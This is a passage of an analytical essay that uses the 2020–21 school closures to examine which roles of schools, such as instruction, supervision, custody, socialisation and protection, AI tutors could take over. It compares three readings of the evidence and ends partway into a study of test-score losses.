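# What pandemic remote schooling shows about the roles of schools that AI cannot replace

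## What schools do and what the closures took away

In May 2025 Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, predicted that computers would do most teaching but that schools would survive "because you still need childcare", as Ivanova reported in *Duolingo CEO says AI is a better teacher than humans* (2025). He assumes that schools do two jobs, teaching and childcare, and that software can take over only the teaching. The school closures of 2020 and 2021 are the nearest thing to a test of that assumption.

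In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, governments in nearly every country closed school buildings. For anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, pupils had remote schooling, meaning lessons at home by video call, online platform, television, radio or paper packet. Many later went back on a hybrid timetable, which mixed days or hours in the building with remote lessons. The closures can show what happens to children and their parents when lessons reach the home but the rest of what schools provide does not. They cannot show how well AI teaches, because AI tutors, meaning software built on a generative AI model that explains, questions and gives feedback in conversation, were not used.

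### The jobs a school does

Critics of schooling had listed these jobs long before the pandemic closed schools. In *Deschooling Society* (1971), the social critic Ivan Illich named custodial care, selection, indoctrination and learning among the functions of modern school systems. His collaborator Everett Reimer discussed the same four at more length in *School is Dead* (1971). Selection meant sorting the young into the jobs and ranks they would hold as adults. Indoctrination meant teaching them what to value, including the belief that one learns by being taught. Reimer called childcare the most tangible service that schools provide. He thought it had first claim on their money, because parents naturally care whether their children are safe and comfortable, and that the other functions competed for what was left.

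Both men wanted to separate the jobs. Illich thought that the functions were "inextricably mingled" in the buildings, the curriculum and the teachers, and therefore in the budget. He cited Title One, a federal programme that spent over three billion dollars in American schools between 1965 and 1968 to help disadvantaged children. He saw no significant improvement in their learning, partly, he argued, because the money had paid for custody, indoctrination and selection as well as education. His remedy was to end compulsory schooling and let people learn skills from anyone who had them. Von Ahn instead forecasts that school buildings will stay open while machines do the teaching. Both assume that learning does not need the rest of the school.

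The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, views schools more favourably than Illich does but lists similar functions. *Back to the Future of Education* (2020) names academic learning, personal and civic development, care, socialisation and certification as what people value in schooling. Certification roughly corresponds to Illich's selection, and personal and civic development covers some of what he called indoctrination.

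These lists are a little too coarse for deciding what AI could take over, though some of the roles are easy to define. Instruction is teaching knowledge and skills by explaining, setting practice, giving feedback and choosing what comes next. The custodial role is keeping children safe and supervised during the day, which frees their parents to work. Socialization is learning to live with others through contact with peers and with adults outside the family. The protective role is noticing and acting on abuse, hunger, illness or distress, as when a teacher sees a bruise or a school kitchen serves a child's only proper meal of the day.

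Illich's four roles leave out one between instruction and custody, the supervision of learning. An adult has to make sure that a pupil turns up, starts, keeps going and asks for help. A babysitter who lets a child watch cartoons all morning provides custody without supervising any learning. A tutor on a video call can supervise learning by noticing that a pupil has stopped writing and asking why, but can't physically protect the child in an emergency.

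Reimer came close to this distinction but did not draw it. He cited time studies by Anthony Lauria in Puerto Rico, according to which teachers had less than 20 percent of their time available for instruction, with behaviour control and administrative routine taking the rest. Reimer counted this as evidence that most of a school's budget goes on childcare. The figure is old and comes from one island, but suppose it is about right. A teacher who tells a ten-year-old to sit down, open the book and leave the next child alone is explaining nothing, but the child may learn nothing until someone says it. Von Ahn's forecast depends heavily on whether that time counts as childcare or as part of learning. If it is childcare, any responsible adult can provide it while the software teaches. If it is part of how children learn, the adult in the room is doing some of the educational work, and a child alone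 at home with excellent software will lack something that matters for test scores as well as for safety.

UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, listed the harms of school closures in *COVID-19 Educational Disruption and Response* (2020), which it updated on 10 March 2020, when the closures were only beginning. The list separates gaps in childcare, where working parents leave children alone, from the difficulty parents have helping with lessons at home, especially those with little education themselves. It also includes interrupted learning, lost school meals, parents' lost wages, dropping out and social isolation. Together, these harms give a fair picture of the roles schools play.

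### How long schools closed, and for whom

When UNESCO published that list, 16 countries had closed their schools nationwide and another 16 had closed some. By the end of the month, closures were nearly universal. *COVID-19, School Closures, and Outcomes* (Jack and Oster, 2023) uses a global Oxford database of pandemic policies, in which only Burundi, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan required no school closures during 2020.

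Jack and Oster averaged the days of school closure by region from January 2020 to December 2021. North America had the most, at 535 days, or about 73 percent of the period. Sub-Saharan Africa had the fewest, at under 300 days, or about 38 percent. The United States alone had around 667 days. These counts include weekends, summer holidays and partial closures, so American children missed fewer than 667 days of school.

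Other counts use narrower definitions. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in *Education in a Post-COVID World* (2023) that between March 2020 and July 2022 schools were fully closed for 20 weeks on average and partly closed for another 22. Under the UNESCO definition that UNICEF applied in *COVID19 and school closures*, "fully closed" means that a closure affects most or all schoolchildren. A survey of 142 countries, which UNICEF USA summarised in *1 In 3 Countries Are Not Taking Action To Help Students* (2021), counted only teaching days and found that schools were fully closed for an average of 79 days in 2020. The average was 53 days in rich countries and 115 in lower-middle-income countries.

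That ranking seems to contradict the one by region, in which North America did worst. The periods and groupings differ, but most of the conflict probably comes from partial closure. Wealthy school systems spent long stretches half open, so they look worse when half-open schools are counted as closed than when only full closures are counted. The difference matters for what schools do, because a school that takes a child on Mondays and Tuesdays still supplies two days of custody, company and supervision, and a parent can plan around it.

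The United States is the most studied case, partly because its roughly 13,000 school districts each decided how to open in the autumn of 2020, and their choices varied widely. Using state agency records they had helped to collect, Jack and Oster found that 32 percent of districts spent most of September 2020 in virtual schooling, while 40 percent had in-person schooling available for most of the month. Most of the rest used hybrid timetables, which ranged from half days to a cycle of eight days on and eight days off. By May 2021, fewer than 5 percent of districts were still mainly virtual and 59 percent were mainly offering in-person classes.

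Many American children stayed remote in early 2021 even where schools had reopened. The *NAEP 2021 School Survey* (2021), a monthly survey by the statistics arm of the US Department of Education (NCES), found that 80 percent of public schools with a fourth or eighth grade (pupils of about nine and thirteen) were open at least part of the time in February. Yet 42 percent of fourth-graders and 45 percent of eighth-graders were still fully remote. Some had no choice, and many had families who preferred it. *The federal government finally has data on schooling during COVID* (2021), from the education news site Chalkbeat, reports that about 70 percent of New York City students had opted for fully remote lessons and that only one in four eligible elementary and middle school pupils in Chicago had gone back.

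Some groups of pupils were much more likely than others to be learning remotely. Among fourth-graders in February 2021, 24 percent of White pupils were fully remote, compared with 54 percent of Black, 57 percent of Hispanic and 69 percent of Asian pupils. The share was 59 percent in cities and 18 percent in rural areas. Jack and Oster compared districts within the same state and found more virtual days where more pupils were Black or Hispanic, fewer households used broadband and unemployment was higher. Republican-leaning areas had fewer virtual days. Local COVID case rates had very little to do with how many virtual days districts had.

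### What remote schooling consisted of

During the first closures, in the spring of 2020, 78 percent of countries used television programmes and 74 percent used government-supported online platforms, according to UNICEF figures that Jack and Oster report. Radio was more common in Africa. Much of this material was for pupils to study by themselves, without a teacher. In the 142-country survey, over a third of low- and lower-middle-income countries said that remote lessons had reached fewer than half of their primary pupils.

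In the United States, remote schooling could mean a day of video lessons with classmates, exercises on a digital platform, or a packet of worksheets. Jack and Oster found "little or no systematic data" on which of these a given district used, and nearly as little on what hybrid schooling involved. The Trump administration had rejected the idea of national record-keeping, and the first federal snapshot came out only in March 2021, a year after the buildings closed.

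In that limited snapshot, most schools said they offered remote pupils more than three hours of live video teaching a day. But Connecticut Public (2021) reported that 10 percent of remote eighth-graders and 5 percent of remote fourth-graders got none, and may have been working through packets, software or recorded lessons instead. Another 6 percent of the eighth-graders had less than an hour. By February, among pupils with at least some remote schooling, 24 percent of fourth-graders and 19 percent of eighth-graders were getting two hours or less of live teaching on their remote days.

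In February 2021, reported average attendance was the same for remote and classroom pupils, at 92 percent in fourth grade and 91 percent in eighth. These figures are suspiciously good. School officials supplied them, and Chalkbeat pointed out that the same survey's figures on live teaching missed pupils who had disengaged altogether. It is also not clear what counted as attendance. A pupil who logged in, switched the camera off and went back to bed may well have been marked present, while a classroom teacher would have noticed the absence. The best official record of remote schooling therefore contains almost no information about the supervision of learning.

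### Which comparison isolates which role

One way to tell the roles apart is to compare settings that supply some of them but not others, and the table lists five. Online human tutoring means a person teaching one or a few pupils over video. The entries describe what each setting supplies when it works as intended, not how well it does so.

| Setting | Instruction | Supervision of learning | Custodial role | Socialization | Protective role |
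|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person school | Yes, one teacher to a class | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remote schooling | Some, from live lessons to paper packets | Little; parents do most of it | No | Little | Little |
| Online human tutoring | Yes, to one pupil or a few | Yes, while the session lasts | No | Little: one adult outside the family | Little |
| AI tutor at home | Yes, in conversation | No, unless a parent steps in | No | No | Little or none |
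| AI tutor in a supervised classroom | Yes, from the software | Yes | Yes | Yes, though less if pupils work alone at screens | Yes |

The table has no column for selection because selection depends less on pupils being in school. Governments could still examine and grade pupils while the buildings were shut, and most did. In the 142-country survey, 28 percent of countries cancelled examinations in lower secondary school and 18 percent in upper secondary.

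Switching from in-person to remote schooling changes everything at once, so a fall in test scores after a closure doesn't show which loss caused it. Pupils may have missed good explanations, or they may have missed the adult who made them do the exercises. Other outcomes can sometimes isolate one role of schools. A mother's ability to go to work depends on whether someone is looking after her son, not on how well anyone explains fractions to him. The effects of closures on parents' jobs are therefore evidence almost entirely about custody.

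Online human tutoring falls between remote schooling and the classroom. The pupil is still at home in front of a screen, but a particular adult is waiting and will notice when the work stops. If tutored pupils do well, working at home on a screen was not the main problem with remote schooling. That would not prove the main problem was a lack of supervision, since a tutor with one pupil also explains things more closely than a teacher with thirty. Comparing online human tutoring with an AI tutor used at home helps separate the effects of supervision and closer explanation, because both tutors fit their explanations to one child. To the extent that the software explains as well as the person does, any remaining gap in results comes from whether the pupil has a human being to answer to.

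The best way to test how much supervision helps learning is to compare pupils using the same AI tutor at home and in a classroom with an adult. Because the instruction is identical, any extra learning in the classroom comes from the adult or from the other children working there, though it is hard to separate the two effects. Comparing the AI classroom with an ordinary one keeps the adult, the other children and the building the same and changes only the source of instruction. This tests substitution, which means using AI in place of a teacher's time rather than in addition to it. Von Ahn's forecast implies that pupils in the AI classroom would learn at least as much as those in the ordinary one.

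Researchers usually report the results of such comparisons in standard deviations, because different tests use different scales. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out pupils' scores are. On a test with an SD of 100 points, a programme that raises scores by 20 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect of that size would move a pupil from ahead of 50 percent of the others to ahead of about 58 percent. On a test with an SD of 10, the same effect would be 2 points. Using SDs puts results from different tests on one scale, but the tests may still measure different skills, such as fractions and reading.

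### Why no closure was a clean experiment

Schools did not close at random during the pandemic, and children lost school at the same time as families fell ill and lost work and social contact. A simple comparison of test scores before and after the closures therefore mixes the effects of all these changes.

The standard correction is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that was exposed to something with the change in a similar group that was not. In a hypothetical example, the share of pupils passing a maths test fell from 60 to 45 percent in a town whose schools stayed remote, and from 65 to 58 percent in a town whose schools reopened. If we looked only at the remote town, we would blame remote schooling for the full 15-point drop. If we compared only the later scores, we would blame it for a 13-point gap, though the remote town was already 5 points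 behind. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 7-point drop that happened even where schools reopened from the 15-point drop in the remote town, which leaves 8 points.

That answer is right only if the remote town would also have dropped 7 points had its schools reopened. This is open to doubt because the American districts that stayed remote longest tended to have higher unemployment and fewer households with broadband, and the pandemic may have hurt learning more in such places whatever the schools did. Jack and Oster think that well-chosen comparison groups and adjustments for score trends before 2020 may deal with this problem.

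Families' choices cause other difficulties. Many pupils stayed home even where classrooms were open, so the difference between "in-person" and remote districts tends to be smaller than the difference between a child in class and a child at home. Some families left the public schools entirely. Jack and Oster cite work by Dee and colleagues in which enrolment fell by 2.6 percent in districts that offered in-person teaching and by 3.7 percent in those that offered only remote lessons. In Michigan, families in mostly virtual districts were more likely to switch to private schools, and families in mostly in-person districts were more likely to start homeschooling. The pupils tested in 2021 were therefore not quite the same population as those tested in 2019, and the change differed with the kind of schooling offered.

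Another gap is that hardly anyone measured what the remote lessons consisted of. A study that compares remote with in-person districts puts a child who had five hours a day of live teaching in the same category as a child who had a packet of worksheets. Researchers can adjust for unemployment or broadband, which were measured, but can rarely adjust for differences in the lessons.

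## Three readings of the closures

Because hardly anyone recorded what remote lessons contained, people can draw opposite conclusions about AI from the same closures. Some think that software can take over instruction and that schools will stay open mainly to look after children (the childcare reading). Others think that teaching depends on having a person in the room and that the closures proved it (the presence reading). Others think that the closures were too poor a test to settle anything about AI (the weak-test reading).

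Most people who argue for these readings have a stake in the answer. Von Ahn runs a company that sells software-based lessons, a federation of teachers' unions published one of the best essays on the other side, and the scholars who called the closures a poor test mostly work on online learning. Their interests don't make them wrong, but they are a reason to notice what each leaves out.

### Software teaches and schools look after children

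In a podcast interview that Ivanova reported, von Ahn said that one teacher with about thirty pupils cannot give each of them individual attention, but a computer can. It can also keep "very precise knowledge" of what a particular pupil does well and badly, he said. He also called AI teaching "a lot more scalable" than teaching by people. A software company can serve another thirty users at very little cost, without the extra teacher a school would need.

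Von Ahn's argument also depends on dividing school into teaching and childcare, so anything a teacher does beyond fitting lessons to pupils has to count as childcare. He seems to accept this. When the podcast's host, Sarah Guo, asked whether schools could become childcare while everybody learned on Duolingo, he thought it would be "something like that".

Von Ahn has an answer to the worry that children left with an app will stop using it. Duolingo has run about 16,000 A/B tests, which show different versions of the app to different users and compare what they do. The company has learned from them when to send a reminder and how hard to make an exercise, so that users feel they are succeeding and carry on. Its finance chief has also listed keeping students engaged among the things a good teacher does that AI can help replicate. These are techniques for supervising learning rather than explaining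 material. At its strongest, then, von Ahn's case is the fairly bold claim that software can both explain material and keep pupils working, which leaves the adult in the room with only custody to provide.

That evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Most people on Duolingo chose to download it, and they can leave if they get bored. A ten-year-old with a page of fractions didn't choose the subject or the time. A reminder that works on an adult who half wants to learn Spanish may do nothing for that child, and we can't find out from A/B tests on willing users.

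Von Ahn acknowledges that quizzes and drills don't suit every subject, and he thought "well-produced videos", which AI could not then make well, might teach history better. He also expects the change to take decades, because education is slow, "like government". This makes the forecast modest but hard to check, since a school that looks much the same in 2030 would not count against it.

John Danner proposes a similar arrangement, starting from the teacher's job. He founded Rocketship, a network of charter schools (publicly funded but independently run), and Project Read, whose software teaches reading to more than 100,000 young children. *The Future of Education* gives his argument at length. Outschool, a marketplace for online classes in which he has invested, adapted it from a podcast interview. Danner argues that schools ask each teacher to be wonderful with children and an expert in several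 subjects, but at Rocketship he saw very few people who were outstanding at both. He concludes that the job was badly designed and that schools should split it.

In Danner's plan, pupils spend one or two concentrated hours a day with AI tutors on maths, science, history and language. Adults lead the rest of the day, which goes to projects, teamwork and practical problems. His favourite example is the robotics competition. He thinks a season of building and rebuilding a machine with a team can teach many pupils more real engineering than years of lectures. Like Illich, he wants to separate the jobs of school, but he keeps them in one building. He says families will still need a safe place for their children from morning to afternoon.

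Danner also argues that an eleven-year-old who still can't read well is often deeply embarrassed, even in front of a very kind adult. With a program there is nobody to be embarrassed in front of, and he has watched older learners relax and get on with the work. If he is right, the absence of a person is part of what makes the teaching good for some pupils in some lessons.

Danner and von Ahn describe different schools, though. The adults who remain in von Ahn's schools look after children, while those in Danner's handle quarrels, coach teams and help teenagers find a purpose, which is skilled work and probably needs about as many staff as before. Danner also thinks elementary schools already do a tolerable job, and mostly criticizes the "content cramming" of middle and high school. A reader may therefore be alarmed by von Ahn's forecast for six-year-olds and still find Danner's plan for sixteen-year-olds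 sensible.

Neither man treats the closures as a test that software failed. Danner mentions that parents saw school up close every day during the pandemic and that some came to doubt its quality. He argues that this helped advance education savings accounts in several American states. These accounts let public money follow a pupil to the provider the family chooses. On this view, the closures exposed weak lessons and confirmed that parents need somewhere to send their children.

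If von Ahn's division is right, parents' working hours should drop when schools shut and recover wherever children have a safe place to go, even if nobody teaches there. Test scores should have fallen most where pupils were taught least, and a pupil with good software at home should have lost little. Software and an adult with no subject knowledge should together be able to supervise pupils. Children should have missed their friends badly, but shorter lessons should leave more time for friends than an ordinary timetable does. If pupils in a supervised room do clearly worse with an AI tutor than with a teacher, that would count against the division, because the teacher was supplying something besides supervision and lessons fitted to each pupil.

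### Teaching needs a person in the room

The fullest case for the presence reading is UNESCO's *An ed-tech tragedy?* (September 2023), a book of more than 600 pages by Mark West, an education specialist at the agency. West arranged it like a play. According to After Babel's *An EdTech Tragedy* (2025), the first act covers the extravagant hopes for technology before the pandemic and in its early months, the second covers what happened when school systems relied on it, and the third covers the lessons to draw.

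West's central claim is that education got worse "even when technology was available and worked as intended". He also documents enormous inequality between children who had devices and connections and those who did not, but more laptops alone would not have solved the problem he describes. Long extracts from the book in Ravitch (2023) include the finding that achievement also fell among pupils who had access to distance learning. Lessons shrank to a few academic subjects. Curiosity, physical health and learning to live with other people got little attention, because they were hard to support through screens and few officials had asked for them. In West's summary, education became "less accessible, less effective and less engaging" when it moved from physical schools and teachers to technology alone.

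According to West, governments first adopted the technology to keep learning going, and when learning fell behind anyway, companies and officials offered more technology as the way to catch up. He calls this "technology solutionism", meaning that problems are described so that a technical product is always the answer. He also asks what might have happened had schools sent families art kits, building blocks and good picture books instead of expensive computers, and whether the belief that screens were saving the day prolonged the closures. That last suggestion is a guess. If it is right, some of the harm of remote schooling came from extra weeks of closure, and comparing remote with in-person pupils would not show how much of the harm was due to technology.

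The book appeared amid the excitement over new chatbots, which West addressed directly. "Education is not automatable", he wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *UN* report, and "amoral machines, intelligent or otherwise" cannot be its main drivers. He warned against the habit of using technology to solve problems that have social causes. He wants governments to guarantee in-person schooling in law, even as the technology improves.

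Elsewhere in the same book, West is more cautious. In Ravitch's extracts, he writes that technology "in its current iterations" is "not yet a suitable foundation" for everything communities ask of education, and he calls it valid to expect that technology may in time extend education's reach and improve its quality. This doesn't fit easily with his claim that education is "not automatable". Better tools than those of 2020 to 2022 could overturn the "not yet" judgement, but no improvement in tools could overturn a judgement about what education is. The closures can support the cautious judgement, but they can't by themselves establish the stronger one, because nobody tried to automate education while schools were closed.

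UNESCO has since leaned towards the stronger sentence. Its *AI and the future of education* lists "Teachers are irreplaceable" as one of five priorities, along with closing the gap in access to AI and keeping the tools safe. Beetham, in *How the right to education is undermined by AI*, applies West's findings to AI as well. She is concerned less with learning than with rights, as companies capture young people's data and opaque systems make decisions about them that can deepen discrimination.

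An argument about the closures can only show that something was missing. To say what, people on this side have to describe what teachers do. Punya Mishra, a scholar of educational technology, tries to do this in *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?*, an essay that Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, published on 30 November 2026. He is answering a promise by Sal Khan, founder of the online-lesson organisation Khan Academy, that every student could soon have an AI tutor. Mishra thinks the promise assumes that learning is the transfer of information and that the teacher is "a delivery system" whose speed and patience a machine could improve on. He concedes that if this were right, a tireless tutor would be an obvious upgrade.

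Mishra replies to the picture with a memory. Mrs. Sehgal, his fourth-grade science teacher in New Delhi, noticed his interest in science and took the trouble to tell his mother. He began to see himself as someone who could be a scientist, and this shaped his later choices. In an earlier post, *John Dewey, Mrs. Sehgal & R.K. Joshi*, Mishra (2026) paired her with R. K. Joshi, the typographer who later taught him design. He complained there that most discussion of AI in education has fixated on the Socratic tutor, which teaches by asking questions.

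Spotting the boy's interest may be the easier part of what Mrs. Sehgal did for software to copy. A program that logs every answer and every question could well find a budding scientist sooner than a teacher with a full class would. The harder part to copy is that an adult he admired had picked him out and gone to speak to his mother. Her attention meant something to him partly because she didn't have to give it, whereas a software tutor attends to everyone all the time. But there must have been other children in that class whom she didn't notice, and such a tutor might have helped them a good deal.

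Other writers describe the knowledge that a teacher uses from minute to minute. In Eedi's *AI in Education #6*, Dan Meyer, a well-known writer on maths teaching, points out that a teacher's decisions about a pupil draw on yesterday's lesson, what is happening at home and how that pupil takes pressure. His example of software without this knowledge is Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. A tutor that gives help only on request does little for pupils who never ask, however well it explains. Khanmigo at first gave help only when pupils clicked for it, and nobody clicked. Its designers then had it prompt pupils who clicked into the answer box and out again, and now it is always on. A good teacher knows when to step in and when to let a child struggle, a skill that falls between instruction and the supervision of learning.

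EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom* (2026) reports a study led by Candace Walkington that shows a milder version of the same problem. Seven maths teachers, with 521 pupils between them, used ChatGPT to write word problems around their pupils' interests and had to keep correcting the results. A problem about a particular video game worked, but one about video games in general did not. Seven teachers is a small sample, and this problem looks fixable, since an AI tutor that remembered its pupils would learn which games they play. The problem Meyer raises about home and pressure is harder to fix.

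There is also a historical argument for presence. In *AI Tutors*, Bailey and Warner took opposite sides on Khan's 2024 book about AI tutoring. John Warner, a newspaper columnist and the sceptic, listed a century of machines meant to teach children individually. Sidney Pressey built an "Automatic Teacher" in the 1920s that gave out candy for right answers. B. F. Skinner tried to apply to children what he had learned from training pigeons. IBM spent five years on a personalised tutor built on its Watson system and gave up in 2017. Warner thinks they all failed because learning is complex and people vary, and that Khanmigo differs only in producing fluent replies. But that is a large difference, because none of the earlier machines could follow a pupil's own explanation and answer it, which is much of what a human tutor does. Their failures are a good reason to doubt promises about AI tutors,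 but weak evidence that AI tutors will fail too.

In Ferlazzo (2026), *Does Anyone Really Want Tech-Enabled ‘Personalized Learning’?*, the maths teacher Michael Pershan argues that most people prefer to learn in company, and that even perfect software would not change this. Rich families could already hire excellent human tutors and skip school, but they mostly don't. Bill Gates put half a billion dollars into personalised learning, while his daughters went to a conventional private school, as he had. This evidence is about what parents choose rather than what children learn, and rich parents may be paying for connections as much as for company. But parents' preferences matter a lot for von Ahn's forecast, which is about what schools will become.

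People who hold the presence reading should expect scores to have fallen even among pupils with a good connection and a full day of live lessons, and a return to classrooms to have helped more than better devices did. They should expect supervision to be inseparable from teaching, so that a stranger minding a room of pupils at screens is a poor substitute for a teacher who knows them. They agree with von Ahn about parents' work, though they would dislike hearing it described as the main reason to keep schools. They expect loneliness and damage to mental health, and see these as part of the educational loss as well as a separate harm. In AI trials, they should expect gains where a teacher uses the tutor as an extra and losses where the tutor replaces the teacher. West would warn that a trial could miss the loss altogether if it tested only the narrow academic skills that software is best at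 drilling.

### An emergency is a poor test

The weak-test reading came before any results from the closures. On 27 March 2020, when most buildings had been shut for a couple of weeks, Hodges, Moore and colleagues (2020) predicted in *The Difference Between Emergency Remote Teaching and Online Learning* that people would compare the lessons then going online with ordinary classes and draw the wrong conclusion. They proposed the term "emergency remote teaching" for teaching that a crisis temporarily forces out of the classroom. Such teaching would normally take place in person or in a planned mix of in-person and online lessons, and it returns to that form when the crisis ends. Its purpose is to give quick and reliable access to lessons, not to rebuild everything that surrounds a school or college.

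Designed online learning, by contrast, is planned for the medium from the start. Hodges and colleagues estimate that a fully online university course usually takes six to nine months to prepare, and add that teachers tend to feel comfortable only the second or third time they give one. In March 2020 teachers had between a day and a few weeks' notice, which left no time to make the choices that design requires. These include how many pupils share an instructor, whether they meet live, who gives the feedback and whether test results determine what comes next. The article's list of options, taken from earlier research, already included automated feedback and adaptive lessons, so an AI tutor is one possible design within this framework.

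Hodges and colleagues also objected to "media comparison studies," which test whether a course works better face-to-face or online. They thought such studies worthless for three reasons: a medium only delivers information, and none is inherently better; researchers don't understand well enough how people learn with each medium; and too many other things differ between the two courses. The last reason is strong and applies directly to the closures. The first is odd because it is close to the picture of teaching that Mishra rejects. They don't really believe it, since a few pages earlier they describe learning as "both a social and a cognitive process" and cite research showing that contact with other students and with the instructor improves results.

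If we could learn nothing from the closures because they changed many things at once, we could learn nothing from trials of AI tutors either, since an AI tutor also differs from a teacher in many ways. Randomising a trial solves part of the problem by making the two groups of pupils similar on average, but finding out which differences between tutor and teacher mattered takes more comparisons.

A year and a half later, the same circle of scholars felt they had been right. Moore, Trust and colleagues (2021) argued in *One Year Later . . . and Counting* that universities had made online learning a scapegoat for their own failure to prepare. Two of them edit research journals and had received dozens of submissions that compared an emergency course from 2020 with an earlier in-person one and blamed online learning for the difference. They countered with several decades of studies that found no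 significant difference between online and in-person learning. They also pointed out that institutions which had invested in online teaching before the pandemic came through it better.

All of this concerns universities, whose students can be trusted to log in on their own. *Understanding pandemic pedagogy* (Barbour, LaBonte and colleagues, 2020) applied the distinction to schools in Canada. It argued that established online programmes were quite different from the remote lessons of ordinary classroom teachers, though many people called both "online learning". The distinction holds for schools, but the reassuring research on adults may not hold for children. The original article in EDUCAUSE Review hinted at this when it said that adult learners do best with flexibility, while younger ones benefit from the structure of live sessions that they must attend, which is a form of supervision.

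The best evidence against the view that better design would fix remote schooling comes from American virtual charter schools, which taught only online before the pandemic and had time to plan. Smithsonian Magazine's *What the Covid-19 Pandemic Revealed About Remote School* reports that their pupils were behind, by about a year in maths, and that their courses gave less direct time with a teacher in a week than regular schools give in a day. Advocates of carefully designed online learning can reply that schools with so little teacher time were badly designed, which may be true. The families who chose these schools may also have differed from others to begin with. Still, the example shows that planning ahead isn't enough.

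The emergency defence also weakens after spring 2020. By the following winter, many American teachers were on their second or third stretch of remote lessons, which by Hodges and colleagues' standard is when people begin to be comfortable teaching this way. Anyone who blames improvisation for losses in early 2021 has to explain why a year was not long enough to stop improvising. The best explanation is probably that districts never stopped treating remote teaching as temporary.

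Another reading is that children fell behind because of other things that happened to them in those years. In *Study Finds That Remote Teaching Wasn't Necessarily Prime Challenge Affecting Student Learning*, a teacher's commentary on new research, Ferlazzo (2022) argued that pupils' lack of progress did not necessarily come from remote lessons. He wrote that most of what influences learning lies outside school, and that the pandemic did most harm to people with low incomes. The point is fair, and it counts against both of the other readings, since neither poor software nor an absent teacher is to blame if a girl fell behind because her father lost his job.

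The weak-test reading's most direct point about AI is that remote lessons were quite unlike a conversational tutor, and this is mostly right. Singer's *Dependence on Tech Caused Staggering Education Inequality, UN Agency Says* reports that video calls became the main way American teachers taught pupils at home in real time. A video call carries one teacher's voice to thirty pupils without adapting to any of them, and it makes it harder for the teacher to see who is lost. But some pupils did get software that worked without a teacher. A reader's comment on Ravitch's post quotes West's observation that digital learning applications relied on "behaviourist pedagogies", meaning drill with rewards, that could handle huge numbers of students without teachers. So the closures did test one kind of automated teaching, though a crude kind that was closer to Duolingo's quizzes than to a conversation.

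Current advocates of AI tutoring tend to answer general scepticism about educational technology rather than address the pandemic comparison. John Bailey, who argued the hopeful side against Warner, thinks AI differs in kind from books and the internet because it gives people expertise on demand, not just information. He expected AI tutors to read a pupil's earlier work, hear frustration in a voice and respond with encouragement, and models have improved greatly since then. He also wants AI to be compared fairly with what schools have now, since teachers often take low-quality materials from websites such as Pinterest, and the results of human tutoring in small studies have been hard to reproduce on a large scale.

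In an exchange with Warner, Bailey argues that schools should experiment with AI soon because pupils had recovered only a fraction of what they lost in the pandemic. West had objected to this reasoning a year earlier because it offers technology as the cure for a loss that occurred while pupils were learning through technology. The objection has some force against the companies that sold the original tools, but less against Bailey, since a bad remedy in 2020 doesn't show that a different one is bad now. Bailey also wants AI to support educators, not replace them.

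Several people who defend technology against criticism based on the closures still see a need for human teachers. A developer of tutoring software, writing in the school leaders' magazine District Administration, hoped that after the pandemic educational technology could go back to supporting human teachers and tutors "rather than trying to stand in for them". A researcher interviewed in Education Week (2022) thought that good virtual teaching was possible but needed positive contact with teachers and classmates around demanding material. The same interview mentions pupils who had been bullied by classmates, or who struggled socially, and who preferred virtual school and thrived in it. Even if the closures were a weak test of AI, it does not follow that AI could have filled the roles of schools.

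This makes the weak-test reading the hardest to pin down, but its holders are still committed to some predictions. If they are right, losses in test scores should vary a great deal with the quality of remote lessons, and much of the gap between remote and in-person pupils should disappear once researchers account for illness, income and other factors. Pupils whose remote schools gave them fixed live sessions and an adult who checked on them should have held up better than those given packets of work. The recession should explain part of the work parents lost, though nobody on this side denies that children need looking after. Some of the loneliness should be due to the wider lockdown, which also closed playgrounds and clubs, and a minority of children should have been happier at home. Holders of this reading can't use the closures to predict how AI trials will turn out, so they have to wait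 for the trials themselves. If they are serious, they will accept a bad result from a well-designed AI tutor in ordinary times as evidence in a way they don't accept the results from 2020.

### Where the readings part

On parents' jobs the three sides barely disagree. They part on these points:

- Whether keeping pupils at work takes someone who knows the child, as Meyer's account of teaching suggests, or can be left to software and any responsible adult, as von Ahn's forecast needs.
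- Whether pupils with working technology and plenty of live lessons still fell well behind. West says that they did. People who blame improvisation need the losses to shrink as the lessons improve.
- How much of the fall in scores would have happened with the schools open, because of illness, lost income and disruption at home.
- Whether a child who did not choose the lesson will keep going with software alone. Duolingo's tests on willing users leave this open, and so does the story of Khanmigo's unclicked button.
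- Whether company and care can come from a separate part of the day. Danner would give them more hours by shortening lessons. For Mishra, the relationship that changed his life grew out of being taught.
- Which teacher the AI tutor has to beat. When Meyer praised what teachers know about their pupils, the interviewer from Eedi, a maths-learning company, answered that some British children have two or three different maths teachers in a week, and that non-specialists cover many classes for pupils of eleven to fourteen. An AI tutor might lose to Mrs. Sehgal and still be better than that.
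- Whether better AI could change the answer. Bailey thinks that it will, and West's "not yet" allows for it. West's "not automatable" does not, and Pershan doubts that most families would want the result even if the software were perfect.

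## How much learning remote schooling cost

The three readings differ on how much of the fall in test scores came from keeping children out of classrooms. *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores* (Jack, Halloran and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure this by comparing neighbouring American districts that opened to different degrees in the 2020–21 school year. One of its four authors is Emily Oster, who also wrote the review of closures discussed earlier with Jack, and whom Chalkbeat calls a vocal critic of pandemic school closures. Her views are a reason to look closely at the method, but it holds up well.

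### Neighbouring districts compared

The study covers pupils in grades 3 to 8, roughly ages eight to fourteen, in 2,328 districts across 11 states. It uses the pass rate, the share of pupils who reach the level their state calls proficient. States gave no tests in spring 2020, so the main comparison is between spring 2019 and spring 2021. Over those two years the average pass rate fell by 12.8 percentage points in maths and 6.8 in English, after hardly changing for several years. The maths rate fell by 34.1 points in Virginia, where districts on average offered full in-person teaching for under 10 percent of the school year, and by 3.7 points in Wyoming, where they offered it for 86.5 percent.

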